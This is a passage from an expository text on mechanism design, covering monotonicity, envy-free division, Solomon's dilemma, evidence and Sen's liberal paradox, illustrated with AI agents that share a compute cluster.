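Echenique and Núñez prove that, under mild conditions on the agents' preferences, the subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes are exactly the compromises. The order of moves is essential because the compromise rule isn't monotonic. If B's ideal were hour 12, the compromise would be hour 6. If B's ideal then moved to hour 6 and A's ranking stayed the same, the compromise would move to hour 4, even though hour 6 had become B's favourite.

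The rule leaves out how strongly agents feel, so it avoids the problem of measuring welfare. If A and B are dividing chips and each only wants more for itself, their scores are equal when each gets half, however much the chips help each of them. The result can change if agents care about each other's shares. In one version of the model, where both agents mildly dislike having more than the other, the one that dislikes it more gets the smaller share.

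The designer also has to decide how to measure the size of a set of options, and Echenique and Núñez show that this choice can determine the result. For any efficient outcome in which neither agent gets its favourite, some measure makes that outcome a compromise. That measure may not be the one that seems natural, which counts every hour of the night equally. They acknowledge not having solved the ethical problem of comparing people's welfare, and their mechanism works for only two agents.

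### Shares that nobody envies

An administrator who wants to equalise resources does not need to compare the teams' welfare. A division passes Ronald Dworkin's test, and is called *envy-free*, if no agent prefers another's share to its own. If all chips are alike and every team wants as many as possible, an envy-free division gives each team the same number, which the administrator can do without asking the teams for any information.

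Envy-freeness is more useful when a resource has parts that teams value differently. Suppose teams A and B are dividing 120 chips and 120 terabytes of memory. A values a chip as much as two terabytes, and B values a terabyte as much as two chips. Giving each team half of everything is envy-free. Giving A all the chips and B all the memory is also envy-free, and both teams prefer it.

The *no-envy rule*, which accepts every envy-free division, is Maskin monotonic. Suppose it accepts division z in state θ. Take any two agents i and j, and let s be the division that results from z if they swap shares. Since i doesn't envy j, s belongs to Lᵢ(z, θ), the set of outcomes that i ranks no higher than z. If z does not fall in any agent's ranking when the state changes to θ′, then

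s ∈ Lᵢ(z, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(z, θ′),

so i still doesn't envy j. This holds for every pair of agents, so the rule still accepts z.

*Divide-and-Permute* (Thomson, 2004) gives a mechanism for the no-envy rule that works even with two agents, provided agents always want more of every good. Two agents each propose a division, and every agent, including those two, proposes a way of reshuffling the shares. If the two divisions match, the mechanism carries out all the reshuffles in turn; otherwise, nobody gets anything. Any agent can get any of the shares by changing its own reshuffle, so no agent envies another in equilibrium. Every envy-free division is also an equilibrium outcome, reached when both proposers name it and nobody reshuffles.

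*Nash-implementation of the no-envy solution on symmetric domains of economies* (Dogan, 2016) extends this result to all settings where agents can compare any two shares and swapping shares is always feasible. *A Simple and Procedurally Fair Game Form for Nash Implementation* (Hagiwara, 2019) presents an alternative mechanism for three or more agents.

Thomson's mechanism shares a weakness with the number game in Maskin's canonical mechanism. Suppose both proposers name the same division, in which one share contains everything and the others are empty, and all the agents choose their reshuffles at random. Each agent then has the same chance of getting everything and can't improve that chance by changing its own reshuffle. A proposer that named a different division would get nothing. These choices therefore form an equilibrium, in which one agent gets everything and the rest get nothing.

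### Trading from equal endowments

Envy-free divisions can be inefficient, as the half-and-half split of chips and memory shows. One remedy is to give every team an equal share and let them trade at prices that match supply to demand. If a chip and a terabyte have the same price, A trades its 60 terabytes to B for 60 chips, and each team ends up with the resource it values more. The result is envy-free because every team has the same budget and could have bought any other team's bundle. Under standard conditions, it is also efficient.

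These market outcomes pass the monotonicity test if the administrator bars teams from asking for more of a good than exists. Each team then gets its highest-ranked affordable bundle, which remains its best choice at the same prices as long as it doesn't fall in the team's ranking. Without the restriction, a team might come to prefer an affordable bundle of 200 chips when only 120 exist. No mechanism can offer the team that bundle, so its new preference can't affect its behaviour.

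With three or more agents who always want more, monotonicity is also sufficient for implementation. The no-veto-power condition holds trivially because each agent's favourite outcome is to get everything, and two agents can't both get everything. For two agents, Thomson implements a stricter version of no-envy, where no agent prefers any weighted average of the agents' shares to its own. If preferences are smooth, meaning that the rate at which an agent would trade one good for another changes gradually, this version selects exactly the market outcomes from equal endowments.

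If agents don't always want more, they can be indifferent between shares, and efficiency can conflict with monotonicity, as it did in voting. In an example from *Nash Implementation in Private Good Economies with Single-Plateaued Preferences* (Doghmi and Ziad, 2013), three agents must divide 12 units without discarding any. Their ideal amounts are 5, 10 and 0. Giving them 4, 8 and 0 is efficient, since moving units between the first two agents would help one and hurt the other. Now suppose the second agent becomes equally happy with anything from 6 to 9. It ranks 8 units no lower than before, but the division is no longer efficient, because moving half a unit from the second agent to the first would help the first without hurting the second. The no-envy rule is still implementable here with three or more agents, but the rule that accepts only efficient, envy-free divisions is not. A team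 whose job needs a fixed number of chips could have preferences like these.

### Why equal welfare turns into equal shares

Maniquet and Fleurbaey (1997), in *Implementability and Horizontal Equity Imply No-Envy*, show that any monotonic rule that treats equals equally must also avoid envy. Treating equals equally means that agents with the same preferences must be equally satisfied with their shares. Suppose such a rule accepts a division in which agent i envies agent j. If the range of possible preferences is wide enough, the two agents' preferences could change to become identical without either share falling in its owner's ranking, while both agents still prefer j's share to i's. A monotonic rule would have to keep the division, even though the agents now have the same preferences and are not equally satisfied.

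*Fairness and implementability in allocation of indivisible objects with monetary compensations* reports a similar result when each agent can use at most one object, such as a house or a job, and money can change hands. In this setting, the no-envy rule is the only rule that is monotonic, treats equals equally and meets a mild continuity condition.

Egalitarians might hope to keep equal welfare by defining it using only agents' rankings of bundles. A division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if every agent considers its own bundle as good as the same reference bundle. Suppose the cluster has 200 chips and 100 terabytes of memory. Team A values a chip as much as two terabytes, and team B values a chip as much as one. The administrator picks the largest possible reference bundle with equal numbers of chips and terabytes. A then gets about 129 chips, and B gets the other 71 and all the memory. Each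 team is as well off as it would be with about 86 chips and 86 terabytes.

But A's agent can exploit this rule. If it claims to value a chip only slightly more than a terabyte, its 129 chips seem worth less to it, so the administrator raises its share to about 150. Hayashi (2023) gives this example in *Egalitarian equivalence and implementability imply equal division* and proves that when there are more agents than goods, any egalitarian-equivalent rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium must divide the goods equally. The teams would often gain by trading from that split, but trading would generally break the egalitarian equivalence.

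The theorem assumes that agents can have a wide range of preferences. Hayashi points to an exception, common in datacentres, in which jobs need resources in fixed proportions. Suppose teams A and B share a cluster with 90 chips and 90 terabytes. Each of A's jobs needs two chips and one terabyte, and each of B's needs one chip and two terabytes. Giving A 60 chips and 30 terabytes and B the rest lets each team run 30 jobs, the same number it could run with two thirds of both resources. With preferences like these, egalitarian equivalence is compatible with both efficiency and implementation.

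In general, though, the administrator can check for envy, and so for equality of resources, using only each team's own ranking of the shares, which its choices can reveal. Equalising welfare also requires comparing one team's welfare with another's.

### When people need different amounts

The moral objection to equal division is that it can leave people with greater needs worse off. Suppose two neighbours share a battery that holds 10 kilowatt-hours during a power cut, and one of them depends on a ventilator that uses 6 a night. Giving each neighbour 5 is envy-free, because neither prefers the other's share, but the ventilator would stop before morning. If they could also trade other goods, the person on the ventilator could buy the missing power, but would have less of everything else.

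The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how well off people are by their *capabilities*, or what they can do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in community life. This measure accounts for the ventilator without relying on how satisfied each neighbour feels.

*Extended Social Ordering Functions for Rationalizing Fair Allocation Rules as Game Forms* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2004) models people who choose how many hours to work and then share what they produce. It proves that there is a mechanism that always has a Nash equilibrium, lets all participants choose their own hours, and leads only to efficient outcomes. Given the hours people work, the mechanism also makes the smallest capability as large as possible, which in this model makes everyone's capabilities equally good.

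The mechanism requires a shared ranking of capabilities, and the designer must already know how each person turns goods into capabilities. Only people's preferences are private. Assuming the designer has this knowledge may be reasonable for a ventilator, since a doctor can confirm how much power it needs. It is less reasonable for a team that says its software needs twice as many chips as everyone else's, because the team's agent would have reason to say so even if it were false.

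## Giving an object to its rightful owner

Like need, desert is a reason to depart from an equal split. Suppose agents A and B each claim that their own team built a dataset stored on the company's cluster. The administrator wants the builders to have it because they earned it but, unlike the two agents, doesn't know which team built it.

The best-known version of this problem is the judgement of Solomon in the Hebrew Bible. Two women claim the same baby. King Solomon orders his men to cut the child in two, one woman begs him to give it to the other instead, and he concludes that she is the mother. The trick worked because the other woman didn't anticipate how Solomon would decide. If she had, she could have begged too.

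### Why the impostor can copy the owner

Suppose the agents have the same preferences as the women. The owner would rather see the dataset go to its rival than have the administrator delete it, while the impostor would rather see it deleted than go to the owner.

| | A's ranking | B's ranking | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the owner | A gets it, B gets it, deletion | B gets it, deletion, A gets it | A gets it |
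| B is the owner | A gets it, deletion, B gets it | B gets it, A gets it, deletion | B gets it |

The rule "give it to the owner" violates Maskin monotonicity, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium. Between the first state, where A is the owner, and the second, where B is, the outcome "A gets it" stays at the top of A's ranking and rises from last to second in B's. A monotonic rule would therefore still have to allow that outcome in the second state, although B is the owner there.

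With only these three outcomes, having the agents move in turn doesn't help. When A is the owner, the equilibrium has to give A the dataset, which is B's last choice. B would switch to any strategy that led to another outcome, so A's equilibrium strategy must secure the dataset whatever B does. A can use the same strategy when B is the owner. To prevent this, the administrator needs an outcome that an impostor likes even less than losing the dataset.

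### A price that only the owner would pay

Payments provide such an outcome. Suppose the dataset is worth 100 credits to its owner and 40 to the impostor, and the administrator sets these rules:

1. A either gives up the dataset, so that B gets it free, or claims it.
2. If A claims it, B either concedes, so that A gets it free, or disputes the claim. To dispute, B has to buy the dataset from the administrator for 70 credits, and A pays a fine of 1.

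We can solve this game by starting with B's decision. If A is the owner, the dataset is worth only 40 to B, so B would lose 30 credits by disputing. B concedes, and A, expecting this, claims the dataset and gains 100. If B is the owner, it would gain 30 credits by disputing, so it would dispute. A would then pay the fine and get nothing, so A gives up at the start. In both states the owner gets the dataset and nobody pays anything.

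The game also has a bad Nash equilibrium, in which A is the owner but gives up because B plans to dispute any claim. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone, since claiming would cost A 1 credit and B never has to carry out its threat. But the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would cost B 30 credits. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the multimatum also relies on, rules out such bluffs.

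Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, give a mechanism that doesn't require the administrator to know the right price in advance. It works as long as the agent who values the object most knows that it does, and all the agents know that the one who values it most knows this.

However, such mechanisms give the object to the agent who values it most, who may not be its owner. The economists Jacob Glazer and Albert Ma first formalised this problem in 1989, and Bag and Sabourian describe it as awarding a prize to whoever values it most. If a rival team could earn more from a dataset than the team that built it, the mechanism would give the dataset to the rival. A utilitarian might approve of that outcome, but someone who believes the dataset should go to the team that deserves it would not.

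### What moving in turn can achieve

With payments, the ownership rule passes the monotonicity test because "A gets it free" falls below "B buys it for 70" in B's ranking when B becomes the owner. Sequential mechanisms can implement some rules that fail the test even with payments.

One such rule pays a seller exactly what its work is worth. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, discuss an example in which a good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both parties know which, but a court doesn't. If the value rises from 10 to 14, buying at 10 doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule couldn't raise the price. The following mechanism can:

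1. The buyer reports the value. If the report is "high", the buyer pays 14.
2. If the report is "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and chooses between buying the good for 6 and a coin toss for it at no further cost. If the buyer chooses to buy, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If the buyer chooses the coin toss, the seller also pays a fine of 9.

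When the good is worth 14, the buyer gains 8 by buying it for 6 and 7 from the coin toss, so it would buy. The seller would therefore earn 15 by challenging a false report, compared with 10 by accepting it. The buyer would end up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 if it lied, compared with 0 if it reported honestly. When the good is worth 10, the buyer gains 5 from the coin toss and 4 from buying, so it would choose the coin toss. The seller would then be fined for challenging an honest report, so it accepts 10.

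Moore and Repullo (1988) generalized this idea. If a rule accepts outcome x in one state but not in another, monotonicity requires some agent to change its ranking of x against another outcome. For subgame-perfect implementation, the change can concern two other outcomes, such as the purchase at 6 and the coin toss, if a chain of moves leads to them from x. In the first state, no agent in the chain may gain by moving to the next outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom report that a condition of this kind, with some technical additions, is necessary, and that it is sufficient with at least three agents and a rule that satisfies no veto power.

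Moore and Repullo found that the condition usually holds if there is at least one private good, such as money. Almost any rule can then be implemented in at most three stages, often even with two agents, as long as the rule is ordinal.

### Accepting a small risk

Lotteries are another way around monotonicity, as they were in voting. The economists Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen, and also Hitoshi Matsushima, developed this approach, called *virtual implementation*. It lets the designer make the chance of a wrong outcome as close to zero as they like.

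Suppose the three outcomes are the same as before, there are still no payments, and a third agent, C, also knows who built the dataset. When A is the owner, the target is a lottery that gives the dataset to A with probability 98%, gives it to B with probability 1%, and deletes it with probability 1%. An alternative lottery gives it to A with probability 99% and to B with probability 1%, and never deletes it. B prefers the target when A is the owner, because it would then rather have the dataset deleted than given to A, but it prefers the alternative when B is the owner. The target therefore falls below the alternative in B's ranking when the owner changes from A to B, so monotonicity no longer requires the rule to keep accepting the target.

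The same method works for any ordinal rule if there are at least three agents, no agent is indifferent among all the basic outcomes, and agents maximise expected welfare. Aghion and colleagues cite two objections. Small departures from expected welfare maximisation can undermine the result, and the designer must be willing to carry out an outcome known to be very wasteful whenever the lottery selects it. Solomon, for example, would sometimes have to kill the child.

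### Private deals

Sequential mechanisms have a similar weakness, because they depend on threats that the agents may prefer to avoid by making a deal. Suppose B owns the dataset and A falsely claims it. If B disputes the claim, the two agents pay the administrator a total of 71 credits. B could instead pay A to withdraw. If they split the saving equally, A would receive 34.5 credits for a false claim that should have cost it 1 credit.

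The deal that the agents would strike determines whether a mechanism survives *renegotiation*. In an example that Maskin and Sjostrom take from Maskin and John Moore, agent 2 can choose outcome a or b, and the rule selects a in the current state. Both agents prefer a to b in that state, so they would renegotiate b. If they would move from b to a, agent 2 can't gain by choosing b. But if they would move to a third outcome that agent 2 prefers to a, agent 2 will choose b to get it.

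When two agents can pay each other freely and always renegotiate to an efficient outcome, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the designer can then implement no more under subgame perfection than under Nash equilibrium. A third agent can help by receiving the fines, because the designer can then punish both of the others without wasting the money. The designer may also be tempted not to carry out its threats. For example, an administrator who threatens to delete a dataset but wants useful data to survive has little reason to delete it once the agents have defied the threat.

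### Slight doubts about the facts

The arguments so far assume that the agents know the facts for certain. Aghion and colleagues show that even tiny doubts can prevent honest reporting. Suppose the buyer and seller each receive a signal of the good's value that is almost always right, but the buyer's signal is much more reliable. If the buyer always reported honestly, a seller with a high signal who received a "low" report would trust the report and not challenge it. A buyer with a high signal could then report "low" and save 4. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium comes close to it, however small the doubt.

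They also prove that for any finite sequential mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule, there are arbitrarily small doubts under which the mechanism has a bad equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent acts rationally at every stage given its beliefs.

The ownership mechanism can fail in the same way, even though payments make the rule monotonic. Suppose A owns the dataset, but each agent has only nearly conclusive evidence of this, and when the agents' evidence conflicts, B is usually the owner. A always gives up, and B plans to dispute any claim. If A unexpectedly claimed the dataset, B could conclude that A's evidence favoured B and that A had claimed by mistake. Because B's own evidence favours A, the evidence would then seem to conflict, so B would believe that it was probably the owner and that the dataset was worth buying for 70 credits. A expects B to dispute a claim, so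 it gives up its own dataset.

This argument requires B to be unsure of its own value. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that agents typically know their own preferences better than others do. If B were certain that it valued the dataset at only 40, it would never dispute, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. For monotonic rules, Aghion and colleagues also describe conditions under which other mechanisms can still work when agents have small doubts.

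Doubts about the other agent still matter, however. With a fine of only 1 credit, an impostor in A's position gains on average from a false claim if the chance that B will concede exceeds 1 in 41. A fine of 250 credits would raise that threshold to 250 in 290, or about 86%. Large fines are therefore attractive, but they can cause other problems.

### Retaliation in the laboratory

*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) tested a buyer–seller mechanism on students. The seller chose low effort, which cost 30 and produced a good worth 120, or high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. The buyer then reported the good's value, and a higher report meant a higher price. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and received a counter-offer at 5 more than the reported value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the counter-offer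 price and the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 250.

The mechanism worked badly over the first ten rounds:

| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers choosing high effort | 100% | 57% |
| Buyers accepting the counter-offer after a justified challenge | 100% | 19% |
| Average combined surplus of buyer and seller | 140 | 7 |

Most buyers understated the value slightly, and sellers challenged fewer than 30% of these small lies. Suppose the good was worth 260 and the buyer reported 240. After a challenge, the buyer would earn 15 more by accepting the counter-offer of 245 than by refusing it, but refusing would leave the seller 745 worse off. Fehr and colleagues conclude that buyers refused mainly to retaliate, and that sellers expected this and so left small lies unchallenged.

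In the next ten rounds, either party could opt out of the mechanism, and in 65% of pairs at least one did. Pairs without it earned an average combined surplus of 94, compared with 56 for those that kept it. With a smaller fine, buyers still refused 65% of counter-offers after small lies. However, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports that a new mechanism designed with retaliation in mind achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

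Retaliation may not be the only problem. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) also found that such mechanisms often failed to produce honesty, even when subjects knew the good's value perfectly. For Solomon's problem, *Splitting the baby in two* (Ponti, 2000) found that the mechanisms then in the literature all fail if players adapt gradually instead of reasoning to equilibrium, and proposed an alternative. AI agents that care only about credits would have no reason to retaliate, but a mechanism like this also requires each agent to be confident that the others won't.

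### When ownership leaves preferences unchanged

Every mechanism so far relies on ownership affecting preferences. Suppose instead that the dataset is worth 100 credits to each team, whichever team built it, and that neither team minds deletion more than the other. Let θ be the state in which A's team built it and θ′ the state in which B's did. Each agent's preferences are the same in both states, so no mechanism can give the dataset to A in θ and to B in θ′. This is the same reason that no mechanism could implement the utilitarian choice for the block of chips.

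Payments don't help this time, and neither do lotteries or extra stages, because the agents evaluate all of these the same way in both states. The same limit applies to many other moral facts about the past, such as who received a promise or who arrived first, unless the agents have some preference for honesty. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux study that case.

Even when preferences differ, they may be poor evidence of who deserves the object. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that the biological mother could have been the one who preferred the child killed. It also applies the two women's rankings to a dispute over whether to preserve a nature reserve or build a swimming pool or tennis court there. The same rankings could then justify a different decision, depending on facts such as how rare the reserve is.

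Glazer and Rubinstein (2024), in *Magical Implementation*, try to use the limited ways in which people construct lies to identify the rightful claimant without any difference in preferences. In one of their examples, two exam invigilators who haven't seen the questions overhear a whisper to a student, who then correctly solves α + 1 = 4. Invigilator A, who dislikes the student, claims that the whisper was "α = 3". Invigilator B, who likes the student, claims that it was advice to solve α + 1 = 4 first. If B is right, A could have solved the equation and invented the answer. If A is right, B is unlikely to have guessed the exact equation. B's claim is therefore more credible.

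This approach requires the designer to know how a liar would search for a false story. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a claimant who understands the designer's reasoning might do better by departing from the expected procedure. A capable AI agent might well find a successful lie this way.

### Using evidence

*Hard evidence* is a document or other proof that an agent can present in some states but not in others. It gets around the limit because it changes what agents can do, even if their preferences stay the same. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a literature on implementation with evidence in which the facts restrict the lies an agent can tell, whatever mechanism the designer chooses.

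Suppose the system that created the dataset gave its builders a signed log that nobody else can obtain or forge. The administrator can then give the dataset to whichever agent presents the log. A can present it and get the dataset when A is the owner but not when B is, so the old equilibrium disappears.

Only one agent needs evidence. If B has a log whenever its team built the dataset, but A never has one, the administrator can give the dataset to B if B presents one and to A otherwise. B's failure to present a log shows that A is the owner, because B would have presented one if it could.

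More generally, if preferences are the same in θ and θ′, an equilibrium in θ can fail in θ′ only if an agent no longer has the evidence it was using or has new evidence that gets it something better.

Evidence is useful only to the extent that it tracks who deserves the dataset. If B's team built the dataset but lost its log, the last mechanism gives the dataset to A. If an impostor can forge a perfect log at no cost, both agents can send the same messages in both states, and the original limit applies again. A log may also prove which account created the dataset without proving which team did the work. The administrator would have to decide in advance which records to keep and which should count towards desert.

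## Letting each agent decide its own affairs

Rights often concern who should decide about something, rather than who deserves to get it. Even a few such rights can conflict with the weak Pareto principle, which rules out an outcome if everyone prefers another. This conflict would remain even if the designer knew every agent's preferences.

### Two readers and one book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) illustrates the conflict with two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. In the version in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), a prude doesn't want to read the book but is even more distressed by the thought of a lewd person enjoying it. The lewd person wants to read it but would get even more enjoyment from the prude's discomfort at reading it.

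| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | prude reads | lewd reads |
| Lewd | prude reads | lewd reads | nobody reads |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book when the other isn't reading it. Then:

1. The lewd person decides between "lewd reads" and "nobody reads", and prefers to read. This rules out "nobody reads".
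2. The prude decides between "nobody reads" and "prude reads", and prefers not to read. This rules out "prude reads".
3. Both prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so the weak Pareto principle rules out "lewd reads".

An agent is *decisive* over two outcomes if its preference between them rules out the one it likes less. Sen's condition of *minimal liberalism* requires only that at least two agents each be decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. Sen proved that no rule covering every possible combination of preferences can satisfy both this condition and the weak Pareto principle.

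The same conflict can arise when the two pairs have no outcome in common, unlike the pairs here, which share "nobody reads". Suppose agent A is decisive over a and a′, and agent B over b and b′. From best to worst, A ranks the outcomes b′, a, a′, b, and B ranks them a′, b, b′, a. A's right rules out a′, and B's right rules out b′. Both agents prefer b′ to a and a′ to b, so the Pareto principle rules out a and b, and no outcome remains.

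### Why implementation makes the conflict worse

A designer might try to avoid the conflict by weakening both requirements, as Peleg (1998) does in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*. Under the weaker rights requirement, if an agent with a right to x over y prefers x, the rule may accept y only if it also accepts x. Peleg replaces the Pareto principle with *unanimity*, which says that if every agent ranks the same outcome strictly first, the rule must accept that outcome and no other.

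These two requirements are compatible. For example, a rule could accept only the agents' shared favourite if they have one, and every outcome otherwise. This rule satisfies unanimity, and it respects the weak rights because no agent ever prefers a rejected outcome to an accepted one. In the book example, it accepts all three outcomes.

However, Peleg proves that no rule with both properties is implementable in Nash equilibrium. The proof combines three results:

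1. An implementable rule must satisfy Maskin monotonicity.
2. A monotonic rule that satisfies unanimity must also satisfy the weak Pareto principle. Suppose it accepted x although everyone preferred y. Move y to the top of every agent's ranking and x to second place. Since x has not fallen against any alternative, the rule must still accept it. But everyone now ranks y first, so unanimity allows only y.
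3. The weak Pareto principle conflicts even with the weak rights. In the book example, it rules out "lewd reads". The lewd person prefers that outcome to "nobody reads", so the rule can't accept "nobody reads" either. The prude prefers "nobody reads" to "prude reads", so that is ruled out too.

The permissive rule fails because it isn't monotonic. In the book example, it accepts "lewd reads". If the prude moved "prude reads" to first place, "lewd reads" would not fall in either person's ranking. But both people would then have the same favourite, and the rule would accept only that outcome.

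Unanimity is hard to object to, and a designer could easily include it without noticing that it threatens rights. It threatens them because, if a mechanism implements the rule, unanimity implies the full weak Pareto principle.

### Three readers and six outcomes

*The Implementability of Liberalism* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) defines rights differently and reaches a more positive result. A rule is *choice liberal* if every agent has at least one pair of outcomes such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one to the other, the rule accepts the preferred outcome and rejects the other. If agents can have any preferences, a rule that is both choice liberal and Nash-implementable exists if and only if there are at least three agents and at least twice as many outcomes as agents.

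There must be that many outcomes because the agents' pairs can't overlap. Suppose three classmates, A, B and C, share one textbook, so that one of them reads it or nobody does. Each is decisive over the pair "I read" and "nobody reads". If A wants to read and C doesn't, C's right requires the rule to accept "nobody reads" and A's right requires it to reject that outcome. The same conflict arises with Sen's two readers, so choice liberalism is impossible there even without the Pareto principle.

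Now suppose there are two copies, and that either one or two classmates will read. This gives six outcomes, enough for three separate pairs:

| Classmate | Decides between |
|---|---|
| A | only B reads, or A and B read |
| B | only C reads, or B and C read |
| C | only A reads, or A and C read |

If all three want to read, the rule accepts "A and B read", "B and C read" and "A and C read". Hermida-Rivera implements it with a simple mechanism. Each classmate chooses one outcome from their own pair and names one of the three classmates. If at least two name the same classmate, that classmate's chosen outcome takes effect. Otherwise, A's chosen outcome takes effect.

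Suppose everyone names A, and A names "A and B read". A could switch to "only B reads" but doesn't want to. If any one classmate named someone else, the other two would still name A, so the outcome wouldn't change. This is therefore an equilibrium, and similar equilibria lead to the other two accepted outcomes.

No equilibrium leads to a rejected outcome. "Only A reads" can take effect only if C named it, but C would have been better off naming "A and C read" instead, without changing whom C named.

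This mechanism requires much less of the agents than Maskin's canonical one. They don't have to report each other's preferences, and each does best by naming the outcome it prefers from its own pair, whatever the others do. Random choices don't create bad equilibria either. Whether C's outcome takes effect depends only on which classmates are named, so C gains by naming the better outcome whenever C's choice has any chance of counting.

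### Why two agents are not enough

With two agents, no choice liberal rule is implementable, however many outcomes there are. In Hermida-Rivera's example, Ann and Bob have an advanced textbook and an introductory one. If Bob has the introductory book, Ann decides whether to read the advanced one or nothing. Bob has the same right if Ann has the introductory book. Both would rather read the advanced book than nothing, so the rule must accept two outcomes:

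- s: Ann reads the advanced book and Bob the introductory one.
- t: Bob reads the advanced book and Ann the introductory one.

Suppose that Ann prefers s to t and that s is Bob's least preferred outcome. Some equilibrium must lead to s. Bob would switch strategies if doing so changed the outcome, so Ann's strategy in that equilibrium must produce s whatever Bob does. But then no equilibrium can lead to t, because Ann would switch to the strategy that guarantees s.

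A third agent removes this guarantee. In the three-reader mechanism, A can't take back the decision if the other two have both named B. Hurwicz and Schmeidler's two-agent result, described earlier, assumed a weakly Pareto efficient rule, but this one doesn't. Hermida-Rivera suggests that the two-agent case may be the most important part of the theorem, since contracts typically involve two parties.

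### How the two theorems fit together

Peleg's theorem also applies to three or more agents, but it is consistent with Hermida-Rivera's because choice liberal rules violate unanimity. Suppose all three classmates rank "only A reads" first. Unanimity would then allow only that outcome. But A's right requires the rule to accept either "only B reads" or "A and B read", and B's right requires it to accept either "only C reads" or "B and C read".

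The mechanism can therefore leave everyone worse off than necessary. If all three name A and A prefers reading with B to letting B read alone, the outcome is "A and B read". Everyone would prefer "only A reads", but no one can bring it about by changing only their own choice.

Any choice liberal rule forces the designer to give up unanimity, whether or not the rule has to be implemented. When preferences are strict, the rule must accept at least one outcome for each agent, and at most one of these can be everyone's favourite. Peleg's weaker rights conflict with unanimity only when the designer tries to implement them.

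Choice liberalism also conflicts with no veto power. Suppose A and B both rank "A and C read" first, but C would rather not read. No veto power requires the rule to accept that outcome, while C's right requires the rule to reject it. Hermida-Rivera therefore can't rely on Maskin's general theorem and has to construct a separate mechanism.

### How much freedom this secures

Although the rule accepts an outcome for each classmate, only one of these outcomes can happen. Suppose everyone wants to read and the equilibrium outcome is "A and B read". A has decided to read, and B gets a book without deciding anything. C gets no book and can't change this alone. This doesn't violate C's right, which covers only the case where A reads and B doesn't.

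Whatever the three classmates prefer, it is an equilibrium for all of them to name A, provided A also names the outcome A prefers from A's pair. If they used the mechanism every week, A could decide every time. Each classmate is guaranteed only a veto over one outcome. For example, if C would rather read with A than let A read alone, "only A reads" never happens in equilibrium.

Most people want broader rights than this. Suppose three teams on the cluster each decide whether to let the others interrupt their jobs. There are eight possible outcomes, more than the theorem requires. Suppose also that each team is decisive whatever the others do, and that all three want to refuse interruptions. If B refuses and C doesn't, A's right requires the rule to accept the outcome where only A and B refuse. But C's right requires the rule to reject that outcome, because C would rather refuse too. Choice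 liberalism can't describe this ordinary freedom, though a designer could provide it by treating rights as available actions and giving each team its own switch.

Hermida-Rivera presents choice liberalism as a minimal consequence of liberal values, not a full account of them. The definition does not require an agent's pair to concern its own affairs, and the mechanism would work just as well if A decided whether C reads.

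The designer therefore has to decide separately who should have which rights. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, point out that Sen never addressed this question. They contrast choosing the colour of one's own shirt, which is plainly a personal matter, with smoking in a shared space, where one person's right to smoke conflicts with a non-smoker's right to clean air. Stopping one team's job to make room for another's is more like smoking, because the decision affects both teams.

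### Letting people waive their rights

Allan Gibbard, who proved the theorem on truthful voting, proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. The two readers could then agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd person won't. Both prefer this to the lewd person reading it, so the outcome satisfies the Pareto principle, and each still has a right that nobody else can take away.

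Sen objects that whenever the right conflicts with the Pareto principle, this solution sacrifices the right. Chang replies that the people who give up their rights care more about interfering than about their own reading, so it would be illiberal to stop them from making the deal.

Sen also doubts that the deal is enforceable, since the lewd person might not be able to make sure that the prude reads the book. Chang thinks this shows only that the outcome may be hard to achieve, not that it is undesirable. But a designer who has to achieve the outcome can't ignore the problem.

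A further problem arises if people can misreport their preferences. In *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, Karni (1976) demonstrates this with an example from Gibbard. Angelina wants to marry Edwin, who would rather stay single. A judge is willing to be Angelina's husband.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin | both stay single | Edwin marries Angelina | the judge marries Angelina |
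| Angelina | Edwin marries Angelina | both stay single | the judge marries Angelina |

Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge rather than stay single or marry Edwin. Under Gibbard's rule, people automatically waive a right if using it could backfire. Edwin waives his right if the others could then bring about an outcome he likes no better than marrying Angelina, either by using their own rights or by making changes that everyone prefers.

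If everyone is honest, Edwin keeps his right and both stay single. But suppose Angelina falsely claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. If Edwin refused her, she could use her right to marry the judge, the outcome Edwin likes least. Edwin therefore waives his right and marries her, which is what she wanted.

Edwin could respond by lying too and claiming that he would rather see Angelina marry the judge than marry her himself. He would keep his right, and unless Angelina withdrew her claim, she would marry the judge, which is the outcome both of them like least. Karni concludes that the result depends on the participants' personalities, what they know and how they negotiate.

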